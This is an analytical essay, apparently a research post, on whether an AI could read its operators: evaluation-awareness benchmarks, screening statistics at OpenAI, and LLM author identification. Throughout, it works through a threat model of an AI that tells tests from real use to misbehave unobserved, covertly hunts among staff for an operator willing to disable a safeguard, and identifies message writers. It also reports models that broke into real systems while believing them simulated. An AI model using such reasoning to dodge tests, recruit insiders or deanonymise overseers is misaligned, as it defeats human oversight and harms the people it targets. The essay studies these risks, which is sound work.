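For an AI that reads its operators, their intention to test it matters more than most. A system that behaves well only when it infers that somebody is checking has to tell tests from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

For *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* (2025), Pimpale, Giles and colleagues collected 198 examples, including exam questions, their own chats with Claude, and transcripts of models doing programming tasks. Three of the researchers rated how realistic each example looked, and their average rating served as the answer key. The team then asked several models, in 162 different wordings, whether each example was real or a test. The answers of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged over the wordings, correlated with the key at about 0.6 for chats and 0.8 for longer tasks.

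The answer key was unreliable, since agreement between any two of the researchers was only 0.38 to 0.67. More importantly, it recorded how real an example *looked*, so a model could match it perfectly by sharing the researchers' sense of what seems artificial, without knowing why anyone had sent the message.

Later work used the actual source of each transcript as the answer key. A follow-up by the same project, with 1,000 transcripts, found AUCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on longer tasks. The newest benchmark, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), used 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. It used a set of questions chosen for each model, because a wording that works well on one model can work badly on another. The twelve models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's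 newest model did better than its older ones.

If the scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.89 corresponds to being right about 81% of the time on both tests and real messages. But if one message in 100 were a test, only about 4% of the messages the model flagged would be tests. If it flagged fewer messages, a larger share of them could be tests, but it would miss most of the tests.

In a comment on the post by Pimpale and colleagues, Fabien Roger describes an experiment closer to the threat model. He asked similar questions about 100 prompts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding assistant. Claude Sonnet 4 judged 94 of them real on all three tries, and the other six looked as if they might have been internal tests. A different wording of the questions produced far more false alarms. Since nearly all the prompts were probably real, the experiment shows that a model can recognise its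 operators' ordinary work, but not how often it would notice a well-disguised test.

A model's internal activity may also differ between tests and real use even when its output doesn't mention the difference. Researchers can check this by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell the two apart from that activity. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this signal gets stronger with size across 15 models, the largest with about 260 times as many parameters as the smallest.

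### Purpose or appearance

A model might recognise a test by working out what the operator wants to learn, or by noticing that the material looks artificial. Most of the evidence is for the second. In the experiment by Pimpale and colleagues, multiple-choice answers and placeholder file names such as "foo/bar.py" made models more likely to classify material as a test, while typing errors and changes of mind made them more likely to classify it as real. On longer tasks, formal instructions also seemed to make models more likely to classify material as real, probably because most of the "real" examples came from one coding tool with formal instructions.

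Li and colleagues found that every model they compared rated real conversations as more realistic when Claude had written the assistant's replies than when a GPT or Gemini model had. Differences between the systems that wrote the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, even though the style of the replies has nothing to do with why the user wrote in.

The same benchmark directly compares the two explanations. Some of its tests are realistic programming and office tasks. GPT-5.4 answered "test" at most 5% of the time when the researchers asked about the motivation behind these transcripts, but more than 89% of the time when they asked where the transcripts came from. It apparently recognised that the transcripts came from a collection of tests, but took each task to be something that somebody needed done.

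Some evidence suggests that models can infer what a test is for, as well as notice that it looks artificial. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming against their developers, found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 "almost always" correctly identified one of its scenarios as a test of alignment, meaning whether the model pursues goals it shouldn't. But such scenarios tend to have a recognisable plot, in which a model comes across both a temptation and a chance to act on it. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that probes of a Llama model's internal activations classed existing deception tests as test-like, which suggests that these tests are easy to spot. A model that recognises the plot may still know nothing about the people running the test.

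### Taking the real internet for a simulation

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes models that made the opposite mistake. During hacking exercises, their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them anyway, and they broke into real systems.

Claude Mythos 5 saw many signs that its surroundings were real. It wrote that a website's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", but one step later it decided it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence, on its own, to fresh copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies said 79% of it did. During the exercise, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.

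The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because nobody had asked the original model the question, and it ignored the matter in 27% of its steps. But in 72% of them, it treated the evidence as part of the simulation. The model also may not have believed what it wrote. In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked because they thought their targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation as too strong because it had relied on the models' own statements.

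Two of the other models are clearer cases of misreading. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, and at first concluded that it was inside a full replica. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that a company was real but misread what its operators wanted. It assumed that attacking the company was part of the exercise, because the company was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target.

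Benchmarks in which a model reads one finished transcript and answers a direct question may therefore overstate how well it judges a situation while working on a task, when it also has work to finish, instructions that may be wrong, and its own earlier conclusions to defend.

### What a better reader could gain

When a writer has a reason to lie, knowing relevant facts would probably help a superhuman reader more than sensitivity to style. Markowitz and Levine note that the two best ways to detect a lie are evidence and confessions, and their experiment allowed neither. A reader with access to the company's calendar could check whether anybody has a meeting at nine. It would catch careless liars, and careful ones would have to stick to claims it couldn't check.

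Claims about motives are among the hardest to check. If the reader confirms that compliance forbade changes to the logging, the engineer's request becomes more credible, but a competent tester would also cite a real rule. The writer may even have both intentions, wanting the run fixed while being curious about what the model will do, in which case there is no single right answer.

Testers can remove the remaining clues by reusing real messages. If they mix 100 messages that engineers sent to another system last month with 900 new ones of the same kind, a reader with only the words can do no better than give each message a 10% chance of being a test. To do better, it needs evidence from outside the message, such as a file whose date doesn't fit.

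A superhuman reader would at least know that it was uncertain, which Claude Mythos 5 did not seem to know. But knowing this would do little to help a system misbehave without being caught. If one message in ten is a test that always catches misconduct, a system that misbehaves on twenty messages has an 88% chance of being caught at least once.

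## Deployed systems that screen users for age and danger

In many lie-detection experiments, researchers arrange for about half the statements to be lies. A company that screens its users can't control the mix. Very few users are planning to hurt anybody, some are trying to avoid notice, and every mistake affects a real person. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, screens hundreds of millions of people. It has published some figures about the results, but not most of those that would show how often its screening is right.

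### Guessing who is under 18

In January 2026 OpenAI began using a model to estimate whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. A later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics people talk about. Most of these signals are not text, which makes sense given how poorly models judge age from single posts. A year of activity that peaks after school hours could identify a fourteen-year-old whose messages would fit an adult equally well.

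When OpenAI is not confident about someone's age, it defaults to the teenage version of ChatGPT, which limits content such as graphic violence, sexual role play and the promotion of unhealthy dieting. An adult moved there by mistake gets an email and can keep using the account with the restrictions. To remove them, the adult must prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate and deletes the images within seven days. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults placed in the teenage version object to giving up more privacy to leave it.

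OpenAI has published no error rate for this screening, and its help page says only that age prediction "is not perfect". The only available figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report. As Keegan summarises it in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder, covering the same report, puts the number of under-18s who use ChatGPT each week at about 100 million, so the system would mistake about 12 million of them for adults. These errors were serious because OpenAI had planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. It has postponed that plan indefinitely.

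There is no figure, even second-hand, for how often the system makes the opposite error and takes adults for minors. Without one, we can't tell much from the 12% about how well the system distinguishes the two groups, because a system that put everybody in the teenage version would miss no minors. Suppose that ChatGPT has 700 million adult users in addition to the 100 million minors, and that the system wrongly restricts 5% of the adults. The teenage version would then hold 88 million minors and 35 million adults. If the system wrongly restricted 1% of the adults instead, the teenage version would hold 7 million adults.

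OpenAI also gets more feedback on one kind of mistake than the other. Adults wrongly placed in the teenage version have a reason to complain and prove their age, which gives the company a correct answer to learn from. A sixteen-year-old mistaken for an adult has no reason to report it. The company could therefore get steadily better at recognizing adults without finding out how many teenagers it misses.

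OpenAI's age predictions matter more as the company attaches more rules to them. In October 2026 it announced that users it believes are under 18 would get less practical information about weapons, even if they showed no sign of violent intent. It promised regular safety reports at the same time, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that it did not commit to publishing error rates for age prediction in them. Gulf News' *ChatGPT will now guess your age to protect teens from sensitive content* reports that social media platforms have been introducing similar systems, but gives no error rates for them.

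### Suicide risk among 800 million users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that these rates come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

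Take the 0.15% as exactly right, and imagine a detector that finds 90% of the people who show these signs. It would correctly flag 1.08 million people a week and miss 120,000. The number of false alarms depends on how many of the other 798.8 million users it leaves alone:

| Other users correctly left alone | False alarms per week | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7,988,000 | 12% |
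| 99.9% | 798,800 | 57% |
| 99.99% | 79,880 | 93% |

This detector is hypothetical, and OpenAI has not published the sensitivity or specificity of its own. If a company used the detector in the top row and had a person spend five minutes on each alarm, it would need nearly 19,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the actual team as tiny and unable to keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to read.

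OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote that compares its task to testing for a rare disease. To get useful recall, it writes, "we have to tolerate some false positives". How many are tolerable depends on what follows an alarm. If ChatGPT responds more gently or offers a helpline number to somebody who doesn't need it, the harm is slight. Sending the police to that person's home could do more harm. At the time of its policy post *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

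The 0.15% may include false alarms. If OpenAI counted the users flagged by a detector that finds 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 other users, the true share would be about 0.06%, and nearly two thirds of the 1.2 million people would have been flagged by mistake. OpenAI does not explain whether or how it corrected for such errors, though it warns that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers a lot.

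The estimate also covers only people who write something that shows the risk. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide after confiding in the chatbot but not in her therapist, parents or best friend. She told ChatGPT directly, so it did not have to infer this information from her style. Much of what chatbots learn about their users' inner lives probably comes from such plain statements, which a superhuman reader would understand little better than an ordinary one.

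Less explicit signs are harder to recognise, and many appear only across several messages. A question about medication doses might come from a nurse, but it means something else if the same user wrote about feeling hopeless the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes short notes that carry such context from one conversation to the next. In OpenAI's internal tests on long conversations, the new safeguards improved the rate of safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The company did not publish the rates themselves, so the 50% could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also built the test conversations to be difficult and scored ChatGPT's responses, so the results don't measure how often the system recognises a real person at risk.

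### From an automated flag to the police

Planned violence is much rarer than suicidal thinking, and being flagged for it can have far heavier consequences for the user. OpenAI therefore screens for it in stages, described in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated tools scan what users write and do. Trained reviewers then read each flagged conversation in context, because the tools may pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". A novelist, a frightened student and a would-be attacker can all ask how a past shooting unfolded. Reviewers refer the most serious cases for deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police if it concludes that the risk to others is imminent and credible.

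Between July and September 2026 the company made more than 200 such referrals. Even if ChatGPT had no more than the previous year's 800 million weekly users, that would be about one referral for every 4 million users. An automated tool that wrongly flagged one user in 100,000 would send reviewers 8,000 innocent people, about 40 for every referral. It is therefore mostly the reviewers who have to distinguish dangerous users from innocent ones. They can read whole conversations and look at past behaviour, which a reader of one short text can't.

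OpenAI says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo notes that the company did not disclose how many led to arrests or charges, which countries they concerned, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. To support its claim, OpenAI linked to two news stories, one of them about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Police accused him of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian government. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to keep away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that investigators received only what the man typed and none of ChatGPT's replies.

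*챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a Korean news article, describes a Florida case with a clearer outcome. A 25-year-old financial analyst repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He listed places she often went and described waiting for her in a car park. After OpenAI reported him to the FBI, he pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation. He had also told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said that he owned no guns. A reader who believed everything he wrote would have correctly judged him dangerous but, if the lawyer is right, overestimated what he could do that month.

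Both men were reported before anyone had died, so nobody can be sure what they would otherwise have done. Any warning system is hard to judge by its results for the same reason. When police step in and no attack follows, the referral may have prevented a murder, or the person may never have intended one. The cases the company missed are no easier to count, because an attack can be identified as a miss only if investigators connect the attacker to an account.

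### The account from Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed six people at the local secondary school, five of them children, and died there, apparently by suicide. About 25 people were injured. Within two weeks, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had flagged and banned a ChatGPT account of hers about eight months before the attack.

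Over several days in June 2025 she had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, in The Decoder, summarises a Wall Street Journal account that about a dozen employees discussed the messages and some saw warning signs. According to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to a Canadian minister (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system detected the account and human reviewers examined it. The company then banned the user, but it did not find the "credible and imminent planning" it required before going to the police.

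Survivors and the province of British Columbia have since sued OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), the survivors allege that the system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", and that company leaders overruled a safety team that wanted to refer it. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI denies that the executive named in the suits took part in the decision. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has apologised for the failure to report the account.

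The company lacked evidence that other organisations held. DW reported after the attack that police had visited the home several times over mental health calls and had on occasion taken her to hospital for assessment. They had also once seized guns from the house and later returned them. CTV News' *Here's what we know about the Tumbler Ridge shooter* adds that the owner of the guns had petitioned to get them back, and that the gaming platform Roblox had removed an account she used to create a simulation of a massacre in a shopping mall. The police did not have the chats. Scenarios of gun violence are far stronger evidence of danger when the writer is known to be a teenager with a history of mental health crises and firearms in the home, and even a very skilled reader could not have obtained the police file from the chats.

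OpenAI did miss a second account in its own records. She opened it after the ban, and the company's system for catching returning users did not find it. OpenAI discovered the account only after police had made her name public. Unlike participants in a laboratory test, people on a real platform can come back under another name after the reader has classified them, and those who most need watching are also the most likely to try.

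O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police today because its criteria are more flexible and no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. This change doesn't show that OpenAI misread the messages in 2025. A reviewer might give them the same probability of leading to violence now as then, but OpenAI now acts at a lower probability. An outsider who saw only the number of referrals rise could easily mistake the lower threshold for an improvement in OpenAI's ability to identify dangerous users.

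We can't judge whether a superhuman reader would have foreseen the attack, because the chats are not public. OpenAI refused British Columbia's request for them, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). A coroner's inquest may reveal more, since it will examine the part AI played, as reported in JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Even with the full transcript, we would also need to know how many accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025 but belonged to people who have hurt nobody. If there were 500 of them, a reader who gave the shooter a 0.2% chance of attacking would have been well calibrated, and the company would have had to report about 500 people to include the one who attacked.

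Reporting people who have done nothing can harm them. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law journal article that favours a legal duty to report serious threats, concedes that an unexpected police visit can startle someone and escalate into serious harm. It suggests that experts screen the messages first, and accepts that such a law may not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not clearly imminent.

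### Looking for one rule-breaker among forty staff

An AI that looks for an operator willing to break a rule is also searching for a rare trait, but among far fewer people. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one operator in 100 would agree to switch off a safeguard, and that the AI works with 40 operators. There is a 67% chance that none of the 40 would agree, and then the AI would find nobody even if it could judge every operator perfectly.

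Suppose also that the AI can spot willing people as well as the detector in the top row of the table above, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, though no study described so far suggests that any reader can do this from work messages. Slightly more than half of its alarms would still be false. OpenAI can accept that rate when the alarm leads to a helpline number, but the AI's position is closer to that of a company deciding whether to call the police, because an operator it wrongly approaches may report it. If waiting for stronger evidence raised specificity to 99.9% and lowered sensitivity to 50%, about five alarms in six would be right, but the chance of finding a willing person among the 40 would be only 18%.

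OpenAI also has advantages that the AI would lack. Its reviewers can discuss doubtful cases, and it learns of mistakes when adults prove their age. An AI hiding its search can't ask anyone to check its guesses, and with 40 people it will see too few cases to learn how often it is wrong. People also tell ChatGPT about their despair partly because they want help, but operators have no such reason to mention that they would bend a rule.

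The numbers are quite different for an AI model that many organisations use. Across 10,000 teams of 40 people, there would be 4,000 willing operators, and copies of the model with the more cautious detector would correctly identify about 2,000 of them. This helps the model only if it can use a willing operator from any team. To gain access to a particular safeguard, it needs one of the few people who control that safeguard, so the other 9,999 teams are no use. The copies would also wrongly identify about 400 people as willing, and a report from any one of them could lead investigators to check every copy.

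## Author identification: naming the writer of a text

The strongest evidence that an AI can learn a lot from a short text comes from tests in which it names the author. A model can't score well on these tests by luck, and researchers usually know for certain who wrote the text. Several writers noticed this ability before anyone measured it at scale.

### Writers who tried it on themselves

An early case involves GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 trained to predict text but not to chat. One experimenter gave it an online comment by Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes a great deal about AI, followed by the words "comment by". The model gave Gwern's name a probability of about 92% of coming next. It gave the true author of another comment in the same discussion only about 6%, but that was roughly 1,100 times the probability it gave her name after Gwern's comment (a difference of about 10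 bits). A weaker model with training data up to the same date gave the two correct names probabilities 66 and 576 times lower. Gwern was easy to identify because that forum alone had more than 11,000 of Gwern's comments, and few people wrote in such detail about language models.

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7 had named her as the most likely author of 125 words from an unpublished draft about political television. It also recognised her in a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. ChatGPT identified her from the review and the essay but guessed other writers for the rest. To check that the model wasn't getting her name from her account details, Piper used a private mode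 and had a friend repeat the tests on his own computer, with the same result. She gives passages like these to each new model, and according to FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), Opus 4.7 was the first to get every answer right.

Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* quotes the columnist Megan McArdle on similar tests she ran. To identify her, Opus 4.7 needed 1,441 words of a romance novel she had started almost 20 years earlier and 1,132 words of a newer science fiction novel, both unpublished. A 124-word passage from her eulogy for her mother was enough. She had taken out some of the most specific biographical details, but a eulogy probably still contains more information about its writer than a romance novel does. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the journalist Tom Chivers got the same result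 with part of his 2019 book. This is weaker evidence, because the model may have seen the book in training.

Piper also noticed that the models explained their correct answers badly. Claude justified one by saying that effective altruists famously love the film she had reviewed, which she doubts. She thinks the models pick up small habits of prose and invent the reasoning afterwards. One of her readers suggested that because Piper is known for playing this guessing game, a model asked to guess an author may try her name first. This would fit another of her results, in which Claude wrongly named her as the author of a friend's messages, but it doesn't explain why the model also recognised McArdle.

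Less famous writers have had mixed results. One blogger, who calls himself an incredibly minor internet presence, found that Opus 4.7 could name him from two new paragraphs on a subject he had hardly ever written about, even though it denied knowing anything about him when he asked. Other people who tried this on their own writing had very different success rates. The newer Opus 4.8 refused much more often and never named the blogger correctly. In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, Mills describes giving Claude a whole published blog post and accidentally including the blog's title. Claude still couldn't tell who had written it.

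Identifying a writer takes less effort than it used to. In 2023, jefftk had to write his own code to identify people on one forum, using text by a small group of members. By April 2026, he could ask a chatbot to guess who wrote a passage (jefftk, 2026, *Automated Deanonymization is Here*).

### One text and no other help

Stories like these can't show how often a model succeeds, because people are more likely to publish a startling success than a failure. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) measured the success rate on 18,677 texts. They gave each model a single text and asked for the author's name, the evidence and a confidence level. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no writing samples for comparison, so they had to rely on what they learned in training.

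Most of the texts were peer reviews, the assessments that researchers write of each other's papers. The largest set came from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which never published the reviews or revealed who wrote them, so the models could not have memorised them. Hal Daumé III, who had co-chaired the conference's programme, ran these tests himself so that the rest of the team never saw the reviews. For most of the other sets, the team used texts that appeared online after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

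| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% |
| Unpublished reviews by six researchers | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% |
| New papers on language technology (any co-author counts) | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% |
| New short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% |
| New Reddit comments (username) | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% |
| New published reviews in other fields | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% |

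Other companies' models did worse. On the ICML reviews, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 38%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%. The 55.5% score counts answers with abbreviated first names or missing middle names as correct. It would be 50.2% if only exact matches counted.

The low figure for published reviews is partly due to AI writing. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged about half of these reviews. Fable 5.2 identified the author of only 3.5% of the flagged reviews, compared with 39% of the rest.

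Anthropic released Fable 5.2 less than two months after Opus 5.5, and it correctly named the writers of nearly twice as many Reddit comments. Desai and colleagues ran it at a higher reasoning setting, but that explains little of the difference, because Opus 5.5 gained almost nothing from the same increase in a separate test. Author identification results are still improving quickly, unlike the personality scores, which have barely changed since 2023.

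The format shows that the text is a review of a machine-learning paper, which rules out nearly everyone in the world. If 30,000 people could plausibly have written it, the model needs to get only about 15 of the 33 bits required to identify the reviewer from the prose itself. Naming the reviewer correctly more than half the time is still remarkable, since reviewers usually try to write about the paper and not about themselves.

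### Subject matter or style

A model might name a paper's author by knowing who works on what, without recognising anyone's writing. Desai and colleagues tested this on 34 recent papers that Pangram classified as human-written. Opus 5.5 named one of a paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text. Much of its success on papers therefore comes from the subject, although an abstract also contains some of the authors' wording.

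Identifying a reviewer depends much less on the subject alone. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 2% of the time when it saw only the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% of the time with the review itself. Some reviewers reveal who they are by citing their own work. Fable 5.2 named 80% of these reviewers, compared with 17% of the others, but only 106 of the 1,559 published reviews contained such a citation.

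Fable 5.2 correctly named the writer of a review for *Nature Sustainability*, with 27% confidence, by combining clues from subject and style that would not identify anybody individually. The writer mentions being primarily a wellbeing researcher and takes a specialist position on whether economic growth makes people happier in the long run. According to Fable 5.2's answer, only a few specialists hold that position, and the writer used British spelling, with slight signs that English was not their first language.

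Such explanations are better evidence of what was in the text than of how the model reached its answer. Desai and colleagues checked the explanations that four other models gave for the ICML reviews and found that about 96% of the factual claims they could assess were true. But a model can give a true reason for an answer it reached another way, as Piper suspected.

### Familiarity

A model's ability to identify a writer depends mostly on how much of that person's writing was in its training data. Companies don't publish this data, so Desai and colleagues asked each model to rate its familiarity with a person from 0 to 3, given only the name or username. They then compared the ratings with the identification results.

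Fable 5.2 read the Reddit comments five times. For the 39 users it knew best, it was right all five times on 93% of their comments. For users it said it didn't know at all, the figure was 0.4%. On the ICML reviews it named 76% of those by reviewers with the highest rating and none by reviewers with the lowest. These ratings predicted success on Reddit better than the number of posts a user had made, though that mattered too:

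| Posts and comments in the same forum in a year | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 named the user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% |
| 1 to 50 | 569 | 13% |
| 51 to 200 | 254 | 33% |
| 201 to 500 | 223 | 54% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% |

Fable 5.2 named 26% of the 860 users at least once. The overall success rate was higher, at 31%, because active users supplied more of the comments. The rate was 79% in a forum for C++ programmers and 13% in one about anthropology, perhaps because AI companies train more heavily on text about programming.

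More reasoning helps a model identify authors it knows slightly. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. On very familiar accounts it stayed at about 90%, and on unfamiliar ones it rose from zero to 8%. The slightly familiar group contained only 19 accounts, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A test that allows little reasoning therefore underestimates how many people the model could identify.

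A writer with a low familiarity rating can still be identified, as the minor blogger was. Opus 5.5 named the right user for 4% of the Reddit comments whose writers it rated in the lower half of the familiarity scale.

### Length and confidence

Longer texts are easier to identify. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of the stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words. Each group had only about 30 stories, so the difference is between 4 right answers and 13, and better-known authors may have written more of the long stories. The Reddit comments all contained at least 200 words by the user. None of these tests covers messages as short as the one about the failed run, so the anecdotes are the only evidence for texts of about 125 words.

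*AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested much shorter texts on a different task. For each text, a program ranks about 21,800 others by similarity and succeeds if another text by the same author is in the top five. Random guessing would succeed about once in 4,400 tries.

| Length in tokens | Best program's success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 19% |
| 11 to 100 | 22% |
| 101 to 500 | 44% |
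| Over 500 | 54% |

The fifty-word message would fall in the second row. The result for texts of ten tokens or fewer seems too high to be explained by style, since so few words can show little of it. A simple program that only compares vocabulary scored 16% on these texts, so many of the matches probably come from people who post about the same thing repeatedly. Success rates ranged from 84% on research papers to 9% on reviews of films and other media. Huang and colleagues tested only fairly small models, so their figures are better evidence about the effect of length than about what the best current systems can do.

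A manipulator would also need to know which of its guesses to trust, and Fable 5.2 judged this very well. It named the right author for 27% of the new public texts. It stated a confidence of 25% or more on a quarter of the texts, and 87% of those answers were right, which implies that only about 7% of the rest were. It named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more in 0.3% of its answers. DeepSeek's model was right about 5% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 43%.

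A system like Fable 5.2 could therefore ignore most of its guesses and act on the few that are likely to be right. Its stated confidence is, if anything, too low, so it would have to learn from experience that a name it gives with 25% confidence is usually correct.

### Rewriting and refusing

A writer can ask another AI to disguise their style. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite the texts to hide who wrote them while keeping the content the same. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments and from 41% to about 16% on the unpublished reviews. On papers it fell only from 35% to 31%, probably because the subject and the argument stayed the same. Writers very familiar to Opus 5.5 were the hardest to hide. It named the author of 32 of 34 stories by such writers before rewriting, and of about 27 or 28 afterwards.

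The companies could also train their models to refuse. Fable 5.2 rarely refused when the researchers sent it texts directly. It refused more often inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, where it gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 when it received them directly. The model and the comments were the same in both cases, so the refusals don't mean that it had failed to recognise the writers.

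This makes Opus 4.8's failure to name the minor blogger hard to interpret. Anthropic may have discouraged such guesses, changed the training data or made the model slightly worse at the task. Another writer found that Opus 4.8 recognised him from 500 words of one unpublished post but didn't include him in its first twenty guesses for another. The threat model depends heavily on whether an AI can't identify a writer or is withholding the name. Training a model to refuse protects people from strangers who ask it to identify them, but may not limit what the model itself can infer about people while it works for them.

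### Matching whole accounts

A reader with web search and more than one text can identify people whose style it has never learned. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to match profiles by what people had revealed about themselves, such as jobs, places and interests. One test involved 987 people who had linked their LinkedIn career profile to their account on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then had the system look for each person's account among about 89,000.

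The system could decline to answer if it was not confident enough in a match, and the researchers varied that threshold. When they set it so that 99% of the system's answers were right, the system identified 45% of the people. An older method that compares lists of attributes identified 0.1%. But these people had not tried to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that someone who wants to stay anonymous would probably reveal less.

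Another test shows how small clues add up. The researchers split Reddit users' comments about films into two profiles, one from the main film forum and one from smaller forums, keeping only what each person had said about particular films. Few people share the same opinions about ten films, so users who had mentioned more films in both places were easier to match. At 90% precision, the system matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

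Another experiment is closer to an operator's situation. Anthropic published interviews in which an AI asked scientists how they used AI at work, with some identifying details removed. Lermen and colleagues gave a web-searching system 33 of these interviews, in which the scientists had discussed their past research. The team judged that the system named nine scientists correctly and two wrongly, and it gave no name for the rest. Nobody could confirm all of these answers, but they suggest that a conversation about someone's work can be enough to identify them if the work is public.

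Most of the headline results assume that the person being sought is somewhere on the list. In real searches, many people have no second account to find, and every match the system offers for them is wrong. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision:

Precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a match. *T* is the share of those people for whom the system finds the right match, and *W* is the share for whom it picks a wrong one. *F* is the share of people without a match for whom it names somebody anyway. When π is tiny, the result depends mostly on *F*.

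To test this, the researchers added 5,000 Reddit users who had no match. They report that the system could still find about 9% of the matchable people at 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. But 5,000 unmatched users are too few to establish that precision. In a million searches, 100 people would have a match and the system would find nine of them, so 90% precision would allow only one wrong name. The reported figure implies that the system made no mistakes on the 5,000 unmatched users at its strictest setting. A single mistake there would have implied about 200 wrong names in a million searches, a precision of around 4%. The test does show that the system can be very cautious.

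### One of thirty staff

The assumption that a match exists is much more reasonable inside a company. If an AI system serves a team of 30 people, the writer of a message is nearly always one of them, and identifying them takes about 5 bits of information instead of 33.

Suppose that 12 of the 30 run evaluations, four of those 12 write British English, and two of those four often work late. The message about the failed run fits only those two. Its clues have supplied 3.9 bits, and one more bit would identify the writer. The same sort of clues left about 1,000 candidates when the writer could have been anyone in the world. If the system can also see a calendar and only one of the two has a meeting at nine, it can identify the writer without recognising any habits of style.

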